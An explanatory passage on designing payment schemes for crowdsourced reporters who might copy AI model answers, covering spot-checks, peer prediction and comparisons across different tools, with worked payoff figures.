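A requester that can check some answers should base pay on those checks. Suppose it secretly checks one design in ten and pays 10 for each correct answer it finds. If the model is right 60% of the time, a diligent engineer earns 0.8 per design on average and a copier earns 0.6, whatever anyone else does. Adding Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule could reverse the diligent engineer's advantage, because if everyone else copied, a copier would earn 1.10 in total and a diligent engineer 0.86. A 2016 paper by Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown on combining such checks with peer prediction is subtitled *Peer-prediction makes things worse*.

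Some answers can be checked later. The buyer of a tunnel learns how hard the rock was once the builders have dug through it, so it can hold back part of the engineers' fee until then.

If the requester can't check any answers, it can recruit reporters who use different tools and compare answers only between reporters whose tools differ. This prevents two reporters who copy the same model from earning the score of 0.50, but it relies on reporters to disclose their tools truthfully and doesn't remove errors that different models share.

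For matters of opinion, the requester can also account for the answers of several popular models. It should ask each model more than once and keep the list of models private, since copiers could otherwise switch to one that isn't on it. Even in the favourable GPT-4 tests, a cheat outscored a real worker 6% to 15% of the time, so a low score is a better reason to inspect someone's work than to refuse payment.

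The requester still has to combine the reports into a decision, and diligent reporters who used the same tool may share its errors. Hossain and colleagues advise using examples with trusted answers to choose the voting method before applying it to new examples.
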